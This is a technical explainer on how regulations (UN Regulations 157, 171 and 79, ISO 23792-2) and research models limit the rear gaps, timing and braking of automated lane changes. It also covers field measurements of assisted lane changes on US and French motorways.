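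This geometry does not show how drivers respond. The paragraphs that set the steering limits cite no measurements of followers or of traffic flow. The simulation by Mattas, Albano and colleagues used a two-second lane change, so it cannot show how a longer one affects throughput. An experiment to isolate the effect of duration would have to vary it while keeping the gap and the closing speed the same. Otherwise, a cautious system that moves slowly and also waits for large gaps would make slow lane changes look harmless.

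### The indicator

The indicator usually gives the new follower more warning than the car's sideways movement does. Regulation 171 normally requires three seconds of indicating before the car crosses the lane marking, and the sideways approach to the marking counts towards that time. A car with a lateral acceleration of 1.5 m/s² can therefore start moving sideways 1.6 s after the indicator comes on, and it reaches the middle of the new lane at about 5.5 s. At 1 m/s², it reaches the middle at 6 s.

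Regulation 171 permits a shorter time between the first signal and the crossing where national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get "sufficient notice", but it sets no minimum. Crossing earlier can matter when a fast car is approaching from behind. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, a system that signals for one second instead of three crosses the line with 17 m more space behind it, but the driver behind has had two seconds less to respond. For ordinary lane changes, Regulation 157 leaves the time between signal and crossing to national traffic rules.

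Regulation 171 also limits how long the system may signal. If the car has not crossed the line within seven seconds, the system may keep trying only if national traffic rules permit it. In dense traffic, this limits how long a car may wait with its indicator on for another driver to make room. A short limit forces the car to cancel and start again, while a long one leaves drivers behind it unsure when it will move.

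The working party GRVA had disagreed about time limits for lane changes under Regulation 79. Session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs mention a 2020 proposal for a maximum of 15 seconds for a lane change, part of a set of amendments that had long divided the group. The electric-vehicle association AVERE later proposed seven seconds between the start of the procedure and the crossing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, Japan and South Korea supported this, though the Korean expert would have preferred a longer period. The Netherlands and Norway opposed it, and Norway's expert questioned the benefit.

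### Braking by the car that changes lane

A car that moves into a faster lane may have to brake because the vehicle ahead is close or slowing down, just after a driver behind has adjusted to the car's speed. Both regulations cap this braking at 2 m/s² during the lane change, unless a collision is imminent. Regulation 157 makes another exception for a car that has to reach a stopping place during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

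The system must also account for its planned braking when calculating the rear gap. In the earlier example, the car travels at 100 km/h with a follower at 130 km/h. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds from the moment it crosses the line, it slows to 78 km/h. The follower, braking at 3 m/s² after 0.4 s, then needs 53 m instead of 43 m to stay one second behind. It also has to slow by 52 km/h instead of 30 km/h, and the vehicles behind it have to respond to that larger slowdown.

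If the vehicle behind does not have "sufficient headway time" when the lane change ends, then for the next two seconds the system may not brake harder than it already is. A car that ends the manoeuvre at a constant speed must therefore hold that speed or accelerate, and one that is already braking at 1 m/s² may continue at that rate. This gives the vehicle behind time to widen the gap before it has to respond again.

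The exceptions weaken the rule considerably. Regulation 157 lets the system brake harder to adapt to a new speed limit or to maintain a sufficient following distance, and Regulation 171 lets it respond to other road users. A short distance to the new leader is the most likely reason to brake at that point. At 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires 26.7 m to the vehicle ahead, a time gap of 1.6 s. A vehicle that moves in 20 m behind the new leader therefore has grounds to brake immediately, even if the vehicle behind is only one second away. Neither regulation defines how much headway behind is sufficient.

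Regulation 171 also has a general requirement that the system aim to avoid disrupting traffic flow by adapting to the vehicles around it. An amendment that UNECE's World Forum has since adopted includes provisions on string stability, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Unlike the braking limits, these duties concern other traffic as well as the new follower.

### A reason to change lane, and one continuous movement

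Under Regulation 157, a system may start an ordinary lane change only if there is a reason for it, such as a slower vehicle to overtake, a lane in which the system cannot continue, or a national rule that requires the change. The regulation sets no minimum benefit. A system may therefore change lanes to overtake a lorry that is 2 km/h slower, just as it may for one that is 30 km/h slower, although the first manoeuvre saves much less time and may affect the new follower as much.

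Regulation 171 requires a "justifiable reason" for a lane change only when the system proposes it and the driver confirms it, not when the driver requests it directly. The reason must still exist when the car begins to change lanes. If the reason was a slow lorry ahead, for example, and the lorry has since sped up, the system must cancel the lane change even though the driver has confirmed it.

Regulation 157 also allows an ordinary lane change only if the system predicts that the car will complete it before coming to a standstill, and Regulation 171 has a similar rule for lane changes that the driver confirms. A car that stops halfway blocks two lanes. In stop-and-go traffic, this rules out some lane changes even where there is enough space, because the traffic ahead in the target lane is about to stop.

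Both regulations also require systems to aim for one continuous movement and to complete it without undue delay. A human driver who wants to enter a full lane may edge towards the line and wait there until somebody gives way. If an automated car did this, the driver behind would not know whether it was about to move over, and it might already be taking up space in both lanes. The rule makes the car's movement easier to predict, but leaves it only its indicator and changes in speed to signal that it needs room.

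If the situation changes during a lane change, a level 3 system may abandon the manoeuvre and return to its original lane, traffic permitting. It may keep the indicator on while crossing several lanes in a row, but following drivers must be able to recognise each lane change as a separate one.

### The ISO standard for level 3 systems

A new international standard describes the same movement in finer steps. ISO 23792-2, which ISO (2026), the International Organization for Standardization, published in March, covers discretionary lane changes by level 3 systems on motorways. It is voluntary, unlike the UN regulations in the countries that apply them. It divides a lane change into seven phases, numbered from zero:

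- In phase 0 there is no reason to change lane, and the function is idle.
- In phase 1 a reason exists and the system looks for a gap.
- In phase 2 the indicator comes on. The manufacturer decides how the system cancels the attempt if it cannot start moving within a certain time.
- In phase 3 the system has confirmed the gap and moves sideways within its own lane.
- In phase 4 at least one tyre is on the lane marking.
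- Phase 5 is the point of no return, with at least half of the car's front over the line.
- In phase 6 all tyres are in the new lane. Any further centring may be a separate movement.

The system has to keep checking the gap until phase 5. After that, it may finish the lane change even if a new vehicle approaches from behind. In a sine-shaped movement at 1 m/s², only about 0.7 s passes between the tyre reaching the line and the car being halfway across. The system therefore has little time to abort once it has begun to cross, so most of the protection has to come from the check beforehand.

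Under the standard, no tyre may touch the lane marking until three seconds after the indicator comes on. This is slightly stricter than Regulation 171, which applies the three seconds to crossing the marking's outer edge. The standard also makes continuous movement measurable by allowing only one peak in lateral speed once a tyre is on the marking, unless the system has to cancel the lane change. A car that paused on the line and then moved on would produce two peaks.

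ISO calculates the required gaps to the new follower and the new leader from the same elements as the UN formula, and adds a minimum distance for low speeds. The UN rule of one second of travel leaves less than 3 m at 10 km/h.

The standard also limits lateral acceleration, lateral jerk and the duration of the manoeuvre, and has a clause headed "Operational limit". The free sample omits the values, which are in the full text that ISO sells. The lateral acceleration limit could be stricter or looser than the 1 m/s² in Regulation 157, but a level 3 car that needs approval under that regulation must meet the regulation's limits either way.

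ISO uses "discretionary" more broadly than traffic engineers do. Its example reasons for a discretionary lane change include overtaking, a request from the user, and keeping to the planned route, the last of which traffic engineers would count as mandatory. Part 1 of the series (ISO, 2026) lists a separate part on mandatory lane changes as in preparation.

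## Limits proposed by researchers

Researchers have proposed limits since the 1990s. Most are distances like the UN critical distance, and they differ mainly in whether they assume that the new follower holds its speed, brakes as an ordinary driver would, or must cope with an emergency stop. For a car at 100 km/h and a follower at 130 km/h, the required rear gap ranges from 42 m to more than 400 m depending on the assumption.

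### Minimum spacing from vehicle motion

Jula, Kosmatopoulos and Ioannou (1999), in *Collision Avoidance Analysis for Lane Changing and Merging*, calculated how far apart vehicles must be at the start of a lane change so that none of them touch. The old and new leaders and followers all hold constant speeds. The car changing lane makes a sine-shaped sideways movement and changes speed evenly until it matches the traffic in the new lane. When the new follower is faster, the minimum rear gap is

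s = (v_rear − v_ego) × t_long / 2

where t_long is the time the car takes to reach the follower's speed. The reasoning is the same as for the braking term in the UN formula, except that here the car speeds up instead of the follower slowing down.

Jula and colleagues set t_long to 10 s in their simulations. A car that accelerates from 100 to 130 km/h in that time, at 0.83 m/s², needs a gap of 42 m, almost the same as the UN's 43 m. Under the UN formula, however, the follower slows to 100 km/h and ends up 28 m behind, whereas under the formula of Jula and colleagues it keeps going at 130 km/h and the two cars end up bumper to bumper. Adding a one-second gap at that speed would raise the requirement to 78 m.

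The main weakness is the assumption that the follower never reacts. If the follower stays at 100 km/h, the gap keeps closing throughout the calculation, which ran for 50 s in the simulations. The required gap is then 417 m, although any attentive driver would slow down long before closing it.

The formula is very permissive when the new follower is slower than the car changing lanes. In a five-second lane change, contact with the follower becomes possible only after 2.95 s. A follower that is 10 km/h slower drops back 8 m in that time, so the formula allows the car to start the manoeuvre with the follower alongside. UN Regulation 157 would require a gap of 25 m if that follower were travelling at 90 km/h.

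Jula and colleagues also let the car adjust its speed in its own lane before moving over. If the faster follower is only 25 m behind, the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² for 3.3 s to reach 124 km/h, while the gap shrinks to 8.3 m. That gap is exactly the formula's minimum for the remaining speed difference of 6 km/h, but it puts the follower less than a quarter of a second behind. The car also needs a clear road ahead to accelerate, which it may not have behind a slow lorry.

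Harder adjustment moves a car into a safe position sooner, but Jula and colleagues warn that it also sends a larger "shock wave" down the original lane and reduces the highway's throughput. They conclude that designers must trade these effects off against each other. Their formula has no term for throughput, so designers cannot use it to find the right balance.

### MOBIL: a cap on braking, weighed against the benefit

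In 2007, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), a lane-change model that directly limits the follower's braking. It simulates human drivers, and researchers have since used it for automated vehicles too. A simulated driver changes lane only if the model's safety and incentive conditions both hold.

The safety condition is

a_follower ≥ −b_safe

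where a_follower is the new follower's acceleration after the lane change, negative if it brakes, and b_safe is the hardest braking allowed. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), a description of the model, puts b_safe at about 4 m/s².

The incentive condition is

gain of the car changing lane > p × (combined loss of the two followers) + threshold

Gains and losses are changes in acceleration, measured in m/s². The lane-changing vehicle's new follower usually has to slow down, and its old follower usually gains room. The threshold prevents lane changes for a trivial advantage. The politeness factor p sets how much the followers' loss counts.

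For example, suppose a car behind a lorry would gain 1.0 m/s² by changing lane, while the new follower would lose 1.5 m/s² and the old follower would gain 0.3 m/s², a combined loss of 1.2 m/s² for the two followers. With a threshold of 0.2 m/s², an egoistic driver (p = 0) needs a gain of more than 0.2 m/s² and changes lane. At p = 0.5 the gain must exceed 0.8 m/s², and the driver still changes lane. At p = 1 it must exceed 1.4 m/s², and the driver stays behind the lorry. According to *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, p values of 0.2 and somewhat above produce realistic lane changes.

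The incentive condition also protects the car that changes lane. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) points out that a driver who moved in too close behind another vehicle would have to brake, which would cancel the gain.

The UN critical distance is a braking cap as well. Solving its formula for the braking gives

a = (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2 × (s − (v_rear − v_ego) × t_reaction − v_ego × t_gap))

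and the rule is that a may not exceed 3 m/s². This is MOBIL's safety condition with a delay before the braking and a reserve distance after it. PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, a manual page for the traffic simulator Vissim, translates Regulation 157 in the same way: the simulated car waits as long as the follower would have to brake too sharply.

The UN formula has no equivalent of the politeness factor, the only term in either rule that weighs the disadvantage to other drivers against the benefit of the lane change.

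### How hard would the follower brake?

MOBIL needs a separate model to predict the follower's braking, and its results depend heavily on that choice. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, in which each driver has a desired gap to the vehicle ahead:

s* = s_0 + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here s_0 is the gap at a standstill, v the driver's speed, T the preferred time gap, Δv the closing speed, a the driver's maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. A driver already at the desired speed brakes at a × (s*/s)², where s is the actual gap, so halving the gap quadruples the braking.

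*Agents for Traffic Simulation* lists values for a "normal" driver: s_0 = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.4 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². If such a driver wants to hold 130 km/h and a car at 100 km/h moves in ahead, the desired gap is 146 m. Braking stays within 4 m/s² only if the actual gap is at least 86 m, twice the UN's 43 m, even though the UN braking cap is stricter. With the values for an "aggressive" driver, the minimum is still 66 m.

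At the UN's distance of 43 m, the "normal" driver would brake at 16 m/s², far beyond what a car's brakes can do. The model assumes the driver tries to restore the desired gap at once, while the UN formula assumes the driver slows steadily and accepts a one-second gap at the end. A braking cap is therefore meaningful only with a rule for calculating the braking.

MOBIL also considers only the two immediate followers, at a single moment. If the vehicle behind the new follower has to brake even harder, the model leaves out that braking. A higher politeness setting may still help. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which automated vehicles with high politeness improved both traffic efficiency and safety in traffic shared with human drivers.

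### Varying the safety and incentive thresholds together

In *A rigorous multi-population multi-lane hybrid traffic model and its mean-field limit*, Kardous, Hayat and colleagues (2022) found a case where a lower cap on imposed braking made traffic less smooth.

The simulation used a three-lane ring road with the same number of cars in every lane. The middle lane was 240 m long and held 24 cars, or 100 per kilometre, several times the density at which a motorway lane reaches capacity. The cars started almost evenly spaced and could brake at no more than 4 m/s². Their car-following model produces stop-and-go waves.

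The lane-change rules came from MOBIL, without the politeness factor. A driver changed lanes if the gain in acceleration exceeded an incentive threshold and neither the driver nor the new follower would have to brake harder than a safety threshold. Each driver also had to wait a minimum time between lane changes. Kardous and colleagues varied the incentive threshold from 0.6 to 3 m/s² and the safety threshold from 0.5 to 5 m/s². At 5 m/s² the safety condition offered no protection, because the cars could not brake that hard.

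With a strict safety threshold of 0.5 m/s² and an incentive threshold of 3 m/s², drivers seldom changed lane and the traffic remained unstable. With a loose safety threshold of 4 m/s² and an incentive threshold of 0.6 m/s², drivers changed lane very often. After about 200 s the traffic flowed at a nearly uniform speed, probably because drivers moved over at the slightest difference in speed, which evened out the lanes. Kardous and colleagues warn that real drivers do not behave like this and that such lane changes would be "extremely dangerous".

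The study is weak evidence for loosening the limits on automated vehicles. Its two cases differ in both thresholds, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the safety threshold. The ring has no slip roads, exits or ending lanes, where lane changes are hardest to avoid. The thresholds also described human drivers rather than automated vehicles. But the study does show that a limit on imposed braking can prevent some slowdowns while also preventing lane changes that would have evened out the traffic.

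Kardous and colleagues also added to their model a few automated vehicles that held a steady target speed. These vehicles made up less than 5% of traffic but smoothed it at every realistic combination of lane-change thresholds.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a distance for the worst case

The UN formula assumes that the car carries on normally after changing lane, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, allows for the car braking hard at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, turns the legal duty of care into five rules, including "Do not cut-in recklessly". The rules are meant to guarantee that no accidents happen if every road user follows them.

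RSS defines the safe distance between a rear car and a front car as

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + a_accel × ρ)² / (2 × a_min) − v_f² / (2 × a_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car brakes to a stop at a_max. The rear car's driver needs ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating at a_accel during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_min. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

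In a lane change, the new follower is the rear car. Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, give example values for a similar worst-case calculation. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 6.7 m/s², after accelerating at 0.6 m/s² during the delay. An automated follower needs 0.2 s to respond. With these values, a car at 100 km/h needs 57 m to an automated follower at 130 km/h. A human driver who needs one second to respond requires 89 m:

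- The follower travels 36 m before its driver brakes.
- It needs another 101 m to stop.
- The car ahead uses 48 m to stop, which reduces the required gap by that amount.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, criticise RSS as "overly conservative" and say that it makes lane changes "a luxury in many cases". The opening example supports this criticism, because a rear gap of 89 m is already longer than the average spacing of 72 m in the busy left lane, and the car must also leave some distance to the new leader. Zhao and colleagues would divide the space in front of the follower into a part that no one may enter and a part that the follower can give up on request.

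Zhao and colleagues also criticize RSS, less fairly, for permitting a lane change only if it has no effect on surrounding vehicles. The original RSS paper rejects that rule because an automated vehicle that obeyed it would block traffic. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, comes close to the rule by requiring automated vehicles to aim not to make approaching vehicles slow down.

### Can better parameters solve the problem?

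*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* responds to the objection that its limits are too cautious by arguing that the parameters control the balance between safety and usefulness, and that regulators should set them to reasonable values. The human follower in the example needs a distance of 89 m. This would rise to 137 m if the front car could stop instantly, an assumption that, according to the paper, "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". It would fall to 72 m if the follower could brake as hard as the car ahead, at 8 m/s².

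*On a Formal Model* does not specify the values to use in its formula. To choose them, regulators would still need to know how much each setting reduces traffic flow, which the formula does not include. They would also have to decide which events to study, and researchers who look for cut-ins in traffic data define them differently. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that one earlier definition identified 7,219 cut-ins and another only 1,017.

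Ioannou and Monteiro used simulations to test the effect of tuning. Their automated vehicles could accept a limited risk, defined as the closing speed at impact in the worst case. In their example, accepting an impact at 36 km/h shortens the required time gap by 0.25 seconds, and accepting one at 72 km/h shortens it by 1 second, because the reduction grows with the square of the closing speed.

The simulated road had two lanes, a slip road and an exit, with 500 m for drivers to change lane. When 3,000 vehicles an hour entered, human drivers produced a flow of 2,880 vehicles an hour and completed 569 lane changes. Automated vehicles that accepted no risk produced a flow of 2,640 an hour and completed 190 lane changes. Some became stuck and held up the traffic behind them. The simulation switched any vehicle that had stood still for 45 s back to the ordinary driver model, so the loss might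 have been larger without this rule.

In the simulation, relaxing the worst-case rule to accept an impact at up to 36 km/h restored all the lost flow, bringing it back to 2,880 an hour, and raised the number of lane changes to 536. On average, only about two of these carried any risk by the study's exact calculation. Accepting an impact at up to 72 km/h nearly doubled the number of lane changes and produced 293 risky ones, but did not improve the flow further.

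The result was different when 6,000 vehicles an hour tried to enter and the road became congested. The road carried 4,440 vehicles an hour with automated vehicles that accepted no risk and 4,080 with human drivers, though the automated vehicles completed only 155 lane changes instead of 810. Ioannou and Monteiro attribute the higher flow to speed control that does not amplify disturbances, so the congested case is weak evidence about the gap rule itself. They measured the flow at the start of the merging section, so it does not show how many drivers reached their exit.

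### The Fuzzy Safety Model: grading a lane change

If the critical distance is 43 m, a rear gap of 44 m passes and one of 42 m fails, although the follower would hardly notice the difference. Fuzzy logic avoids this sharp boundary by allowing a statement to be partly true. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used it in its Fuzzy Safety Model.

The Fuzzy Safety Model has its own calculation, but the UN formula can illustrate the principle. In the example with speeds of 100 and 130 km/h, a follower needs a gap of 66 m if it brakes at 1 m/s² and 43 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². A graded rule could score gaps above 66 m as 0, gaps below 43 m as 1, and gaps in between on a sliding scale, so a gap of 54 m would score about 0.5.

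Mattas and colleagues used the Fuzzy Safety Model to rate the assisted lane changes near Nashville by how difficult they were for the driver behind. In a medium case, that driver must slow down moderately to keep a safe distance. A hard case requires a strong response, and the team recorded one.

Grades can show differences between systems that have the same pass rate. Two systems might break the UN limit equally often, one by 1 m and the other by 20 m. But grades can serve as a limit only when someone decides which grades are acceptable and how often they may occur.

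The grade also depends on which evasive actions the model allows the driver behind. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) note that the safety models suggested in Regulation 157 include only braking. When they added an evasive lane change to one of these models, it set a higher standard for automated vehicles, especially at large speed differences. If a grading scheme also counted steering, some cut-ins would be graded as easier to handle, but they would not necessarily disturb traffic less, since a follower who swerves into another lane may force someone there to brake.

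Good grades do not rule out harm to traffic flow either. Mattas and colleagues point out that even calm braking after a close lane change disturbs traffic.

### Limiting the disruption itself

Chavez Armijos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative energy and time-optimal lane change maneuvers with minimal highway traffic disruption*, put a limit on the delay to other vehicles. For each vehicle involved, they calculate

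D = γ_x × (distance lost)² + γ_v × (speed deviation)²

The distance lost is how far the vehicle is from where it would have been at constant speed. The speed deviation is the difference between its speed and the desired speed of the fast lane, which the controller estimates from the speed of nearby vehicles and the speed limit. The factors γ_x and γ_v scale each part by its largest possible value and set its weight. An earlier version of the method considered only the distance and allowed considerable slowdowns.

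The controller adds up the disruption to the car changing lane and to the cars that would be directly ahead of and behind it in the new lane. It chooses the available pair of neighbours with the lowest total and rejects any plan above a set maximum. If no plan is acceptable, it allows more time for the manoeuvre and tries again. The calculation therefore includes the trade-off between disturbing other cars and waiting, which the UN rules leave implicit.

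Squaring the losses makes large disruptions count much more than small ones. If a follower could lose at most 50 m, a loss of 25 m contributes 0.25 to the distance part before weighting, while a loss of 5 m contributes 0.01. This suits a road where small slowdowns fade away, but the method would underestimate their effect on a road where they grow from one vehicle to the next.

Chavez Armijos and colleagues argue that their measure implicitly penalises chain reactions, and a designer can give extra weight to the new follower. But the sum does not include vehicles further back. The method also assumes that every vehicle except the slow one ahead is automated, connected and willing to cooperate. Under those conditions, simulated throughput was up to 16% higher than without cooperation. A regulator would find the limit difficult to enforce because it is an abstract score rather than a distance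 or braking rate that an inspector could measure on the road.

### Limits that adapt to traffic

None of these formulas uses traffic density directly, although the same lane change can have very different effects on an empty road and in a full lane. Ioannou and Monteiro's vehicles may revise the risk they accept while they wait for a gap. In their simulation, the median risk of human drivers' risky lane changes was much lower in congestion, where speeds and speed differences are smaller, which suggests why a limit might vary. The draft exception to UN Regulation 171 for speeds up to 60 km/h follows similar logic, but depends on speed rather than density.

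A limit based on traffic density would need information that a single car usually lacks. At 50 vehicles per kilometre, a sensor with a 70 m range covers only three or four vehicles in the lane behind. These are too few to show whether a slowdown would soon reach open road or run into a long line of closely spaced traffic. The car would need data from the road operator or from other vehicles.

The table compares the limits, using the example of a car at 100 km/h and a new follower at 130 km/h.

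| Limit | What it restricts | Rear gap in the example | Does throughput appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spacing (Jula and colleagues) | Contact between vehicles | 42 m if the car speeds up to 130 km/h | No |
| UN critical distance | The follower's braking, with a delay and a final gap | 43 or 51 m | No |
| MOBIL | The follower's braking, and lane changes with too little benefit | 86 m with a "normal" driver | Only through the two followers' loss of acceleration |
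| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | A collision after emergency braking | 57 m with an automated follower, 89 m with a human one | No |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Nothing until someone sets an acceptable grade | Depends on that grade | No |
| Disruption limit (Chavez Armijos and colleagues) | Lost distance and speed | No fixed starting gap | Only through the delay to three vehicles |

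## What assisted lane changes do on real motorways

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured assisted lane changes in live motorway traffic in two countries. Near Nashville, where no UN rule applies, cars changed lanes with less than the critical distance to the vehicle behind, and one forced the following driver to brake hard. In France, a car approved under UN Regulation 79 also left less distance than the regulation allows, but only when the vehicle behind was barely faster.

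### The Nashville tests

Mattas and colleagues drove six level 2 cars along a four-mile section of Interstate 24 for a week in autumn 2024. Each car had a precise positioning system and three cameras, and carried a safety driver and at least one passenger, who took notes and kept in contact with the other cars.

To test safety margins, some runs had one car make assisted lane changes while another test car drove in the target lane, close to where the first would move over. Other lane changes were incidental, made when drivers formed a line for a different test, caught up with the group or overtook slower traffic.

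The team kept only lane changes with a sideways movement of at least 3 m that started and ended with no sideways speed, which left 692, some manual and some assisted. This filter removed measurement noise and many double lane changes. It also removed manual lane changes in which the driver moved over in steps while negotiating for room, so the manual sample lacks some of the most contested manoeuvres.

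In 161 of the 692 lane changes, another test car was less than 100 m away in the target lane. Some of these were manual, so fewer than 161 assisted lane changes had a measured follower. Only cars A, B and C had enough of them for a safety analysis. Car D, which had the quickest system and could suggest lane changes, and car E, the only one that could start them without asking, were being used in other experiments, so they have no safety results.

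### How the cars moved sideways

Car D took about five seconds to change lane and the others seven or more. To describe the movement in detail, Mattas and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's sideways speed:

v(t) = (a / 2) × (1 + cos(π(t − c) / w))

Here a is the peak sideways speed, c is the time of the peak, and w is the time between zero sideways speed and the peak. w may differ before and after the peak. The area under the curve is the sideways distance moved, a × (w_before + w_after) / 2. For the five cars, this is between 3.6 and 3.9 m, about the width of an American motorway lane. The peak sideways acceleration is the steepest slope of the curve, πa / (2w).

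| Car | Time to peak speed | Time from peak to end | Peak sideways speed | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 s | 4.7 s | 0.88 m/s | 0.38 m/s² |
| B | 4.2 s | 5.9 s | 0.77 m/s | 0.29 m/s² |
| C | 3.4 s | 4.6 s | 0.91 m/s | 0.42 m/s² |
| D | 2.6 s | 3.0 s | 1.34 m/s | 0.80 m/s² |
| E | 3.5 s | 5.4 s | 0.87 m/s | 0.39 m/s² |

Even car D stays below the 1 m/s² that Regulation 157 sets as a target for level 3 systems. The fitted curves last somewhat longer than the stated durations, 5.6 s for car D and 8 to 10 s for the others, presumably because they include the first and last moments, when a car hardly moves sideways. All five cars start the movement faster than they finish it, though the difference is slight for car D. Mattas and colleagues interpret this as some urgency to claim the space, followed by a gentler approach to the middle of the lane.

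In their recordings, manual lane changes took longer on average than the ones drivers requested from the system, even though most of the systems had lower peak lateral speeds than the human drivers. This is possible because duration depends on the average speed. In a smooth, cosine-shaped movement, the peak is exactly twice the average. A driver who drifts towards the line, crosses it quickly and then settles slowly into the lane reaches a high peak speed but takes a long time overall. The recordings support this explanation, since the manual movements did not follow the smooth curve that the assisted ones did.

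The brisk part of the lane change matters most for the vehicles behind, because it determines how long the car occupies both lanes. A car 1.9 m wide would straddle the line for about 1.5 s on the curve fitted to car D, and for 2.2 to 2.6 s on the curves fitted to the other cars. A human lane change can therefore last longer overall and still block two lanes for less time.

Each system repeated nearly the same movement every time, whatever the car's forward speed. The main variation was in Car E's self-initiated lane changes, more of which took a long time. Mattas and colleagues think its developer had to allow time for the driver to notice what the car was doing. The people on board did not complain about Car D's fast movement, although the safety drivers rotated between cars and could compare them.

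### Rear gaps and braking near Nashville

Mattas and colleagues compared the rear gaps with the critical distance in Regulation 171, using the longer reaction time of 1.4 s. All three systems and the human drivers made some lane changes with gaps shorter than this distance. Car C complied most often.

The team measured the distance when the car began to move sideways, but the regulation applies it when the car reaches the line, so the comparison is lenient in this respect. In a seven-second lane change, about 2.5 s pass in between. A follower that closes at 20 km/h and does not slow down gets 14 m closer in that time. The longer reaction time adds only 5.6 m to the requirement, so some lane changes that passed the check could have failed at the line.

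The Fuzzy Safety Model gave similar results. It rated some lane changes by humans and by all three systems as moderately difficult for the driver behind. Car C's lane changes were again the least demanding, by a small margin.

Mattas and colleagues sorted the assisted lane changes by the hardest braking they recorded in the car behind. They classed braking of up to 0.5 m/s² as not substantial, 0.5 to 3 m/s² as calm and anything above 3 m/s² as hard. More lane changes fell into the mildest group than the critical distance or the simulation would suggest. The team attributes this to relaxation, in which drivers accept a short gap just after a lane change and gradually restore their usual one.

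Only one assisted lane change, by car A, caused hard braking. The simulation also rated the braking as hard, and the people in the cars involved said at the time that the lane change was unsafe. The team did not try to reproduce it because they were testing in ordinary traffic. Since the system behaved so consistently, Mattas and colleagues assume that other owners' cars make similar lane changes.

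That assumption is reasonable, but one event cannot show how often such events happen. The researchers deliberately requested lane changes with another car close by. An attentive owner might not have done so, but one who trusts the system to refuse an unsafe gap might request a lane change without looking. The safety of a lane change like car A's therefore depends on whether the driver checks the gap first.

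The braking figures may also understate how hard a stranger would brake, because the drivers behind belonged to the research team and probably expected the lane change. Small disturbances are also lost in the lowest band. A driver who brakes at 0.4 m/s² for four seconds slows by almost 6 km/h but still counts as not having braked substantially.

The main limitation is that the analysis covers only the new follower and does not trace effects on vehicles further back. The claim that these lane changes could start shockwaves therefore rests on earlier research. The 276 cameras on this section of road track all its traffic and could supply the missing data. Mattas and colleagues suggest using them to study lane changes in front of ordinary drivers.

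### An approved car on a French motorway

The Nashville cars were not designed to meet the UN distance, but in *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) tested a car that had to, with an assisted lane change approved under Regulation 79. They drove it north on the A31 between Dijon and Nancy in March 2026. Their method also captured lane changes that the system refused, which the Nashville analysis did not cover.

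The test used three cars. The test car drove in one lane at a constant speed under cruise control. A support car followed it at a fixed distance in the same lane, keeping other traffic out and serving as a moving marker. A third car approached in the adjacent lane, and when it drew level with the support car, the test car's driver started the lane change. The team varied the distance to the support car to set how close the approaching car would be, from 20 to 60 m, at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, tracked the gap.

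The team started 27 lane changes, of which the system completed 18 and suppressed nine. It suppressed several when the approaching car was too close, as intended under the regulation. It also suppressed at least one despite enough room, perhaps because its driver monitoring intervened or the manufacturer had added a margin.

In six of the 18 completed lane changes, the rear gap at the line was shorter than the critical distance calculated with the 0.4 s reaction time. In three of the others, the approaching car was out of lidar range, so those gaps were probably long enough. The team chose distances near the limit and repeated the critical combinations, so the one-third share is not a failure rate for everyday driving.

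Measurement error could explain some of the six. The lidar's readings had a standard deviation of 0.83 m for position and 1.4 km/h for speed. Three lane changes fell short by more than three standard deviations, so random error is very unlikely to explain them. The other three fell short by more than two. The researchers also read the moment of crossing from video to the nearest second. At a closing speed of 5 km/h this matters little, because the gap changes by only 1.4 m in a second, but it would matter a great deal with a fast follower.

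### Short gaps at matched speeds

All six short gaps occurred at small speed differences, where the critical distance is little more than the final one-second gap. At 120 km/h, that gap is 33 m. If a car moves into the lane 25 m ahead of a follower and both are travelling at that speed, the follower has a time gap of 0.75 s but does not need to brake. No tester felt that any of the six lane changes was dangerous.

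A system that measures danger mainly by closing speed would also detect no problem. Cellina and colleagues suggest that this edge case may lead a system to miss the threshold, although they could not inspect the software.

The danger arises only if the car that has just moved in brakes. Suppose it brakes at 5 m/s² from 120 km/h, and the driver 25 m behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The follower hits it with a speed difference of 18 km/h. With 33 m between them, the cars would just avoid contact. The one-second rule provides a margin for such braking, which did not happen in any of the tests, so the testers' sense of safety is poor evidence that drivers can do without the rule.

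According to Cellina and colleagues, Regulation 79 requires a single test in which the system must abort a critical lane change, on a proving ground with the test car below 100 km/h. A manufacturer can pass that test with software that allows shorter gaps at other speeds, including normal French motorway speeds.

Assisted lane changes are difficult to check independently because many manufacturers allow them only on mapped motorways. The function therefore does not work on a test track without the manufacturer's help, but it can be tested on public roads. Using lidar for measurements avoids relying on the most precise form of satellite positioning, which worked in both cars at once for only 2.3% of the recorded data.

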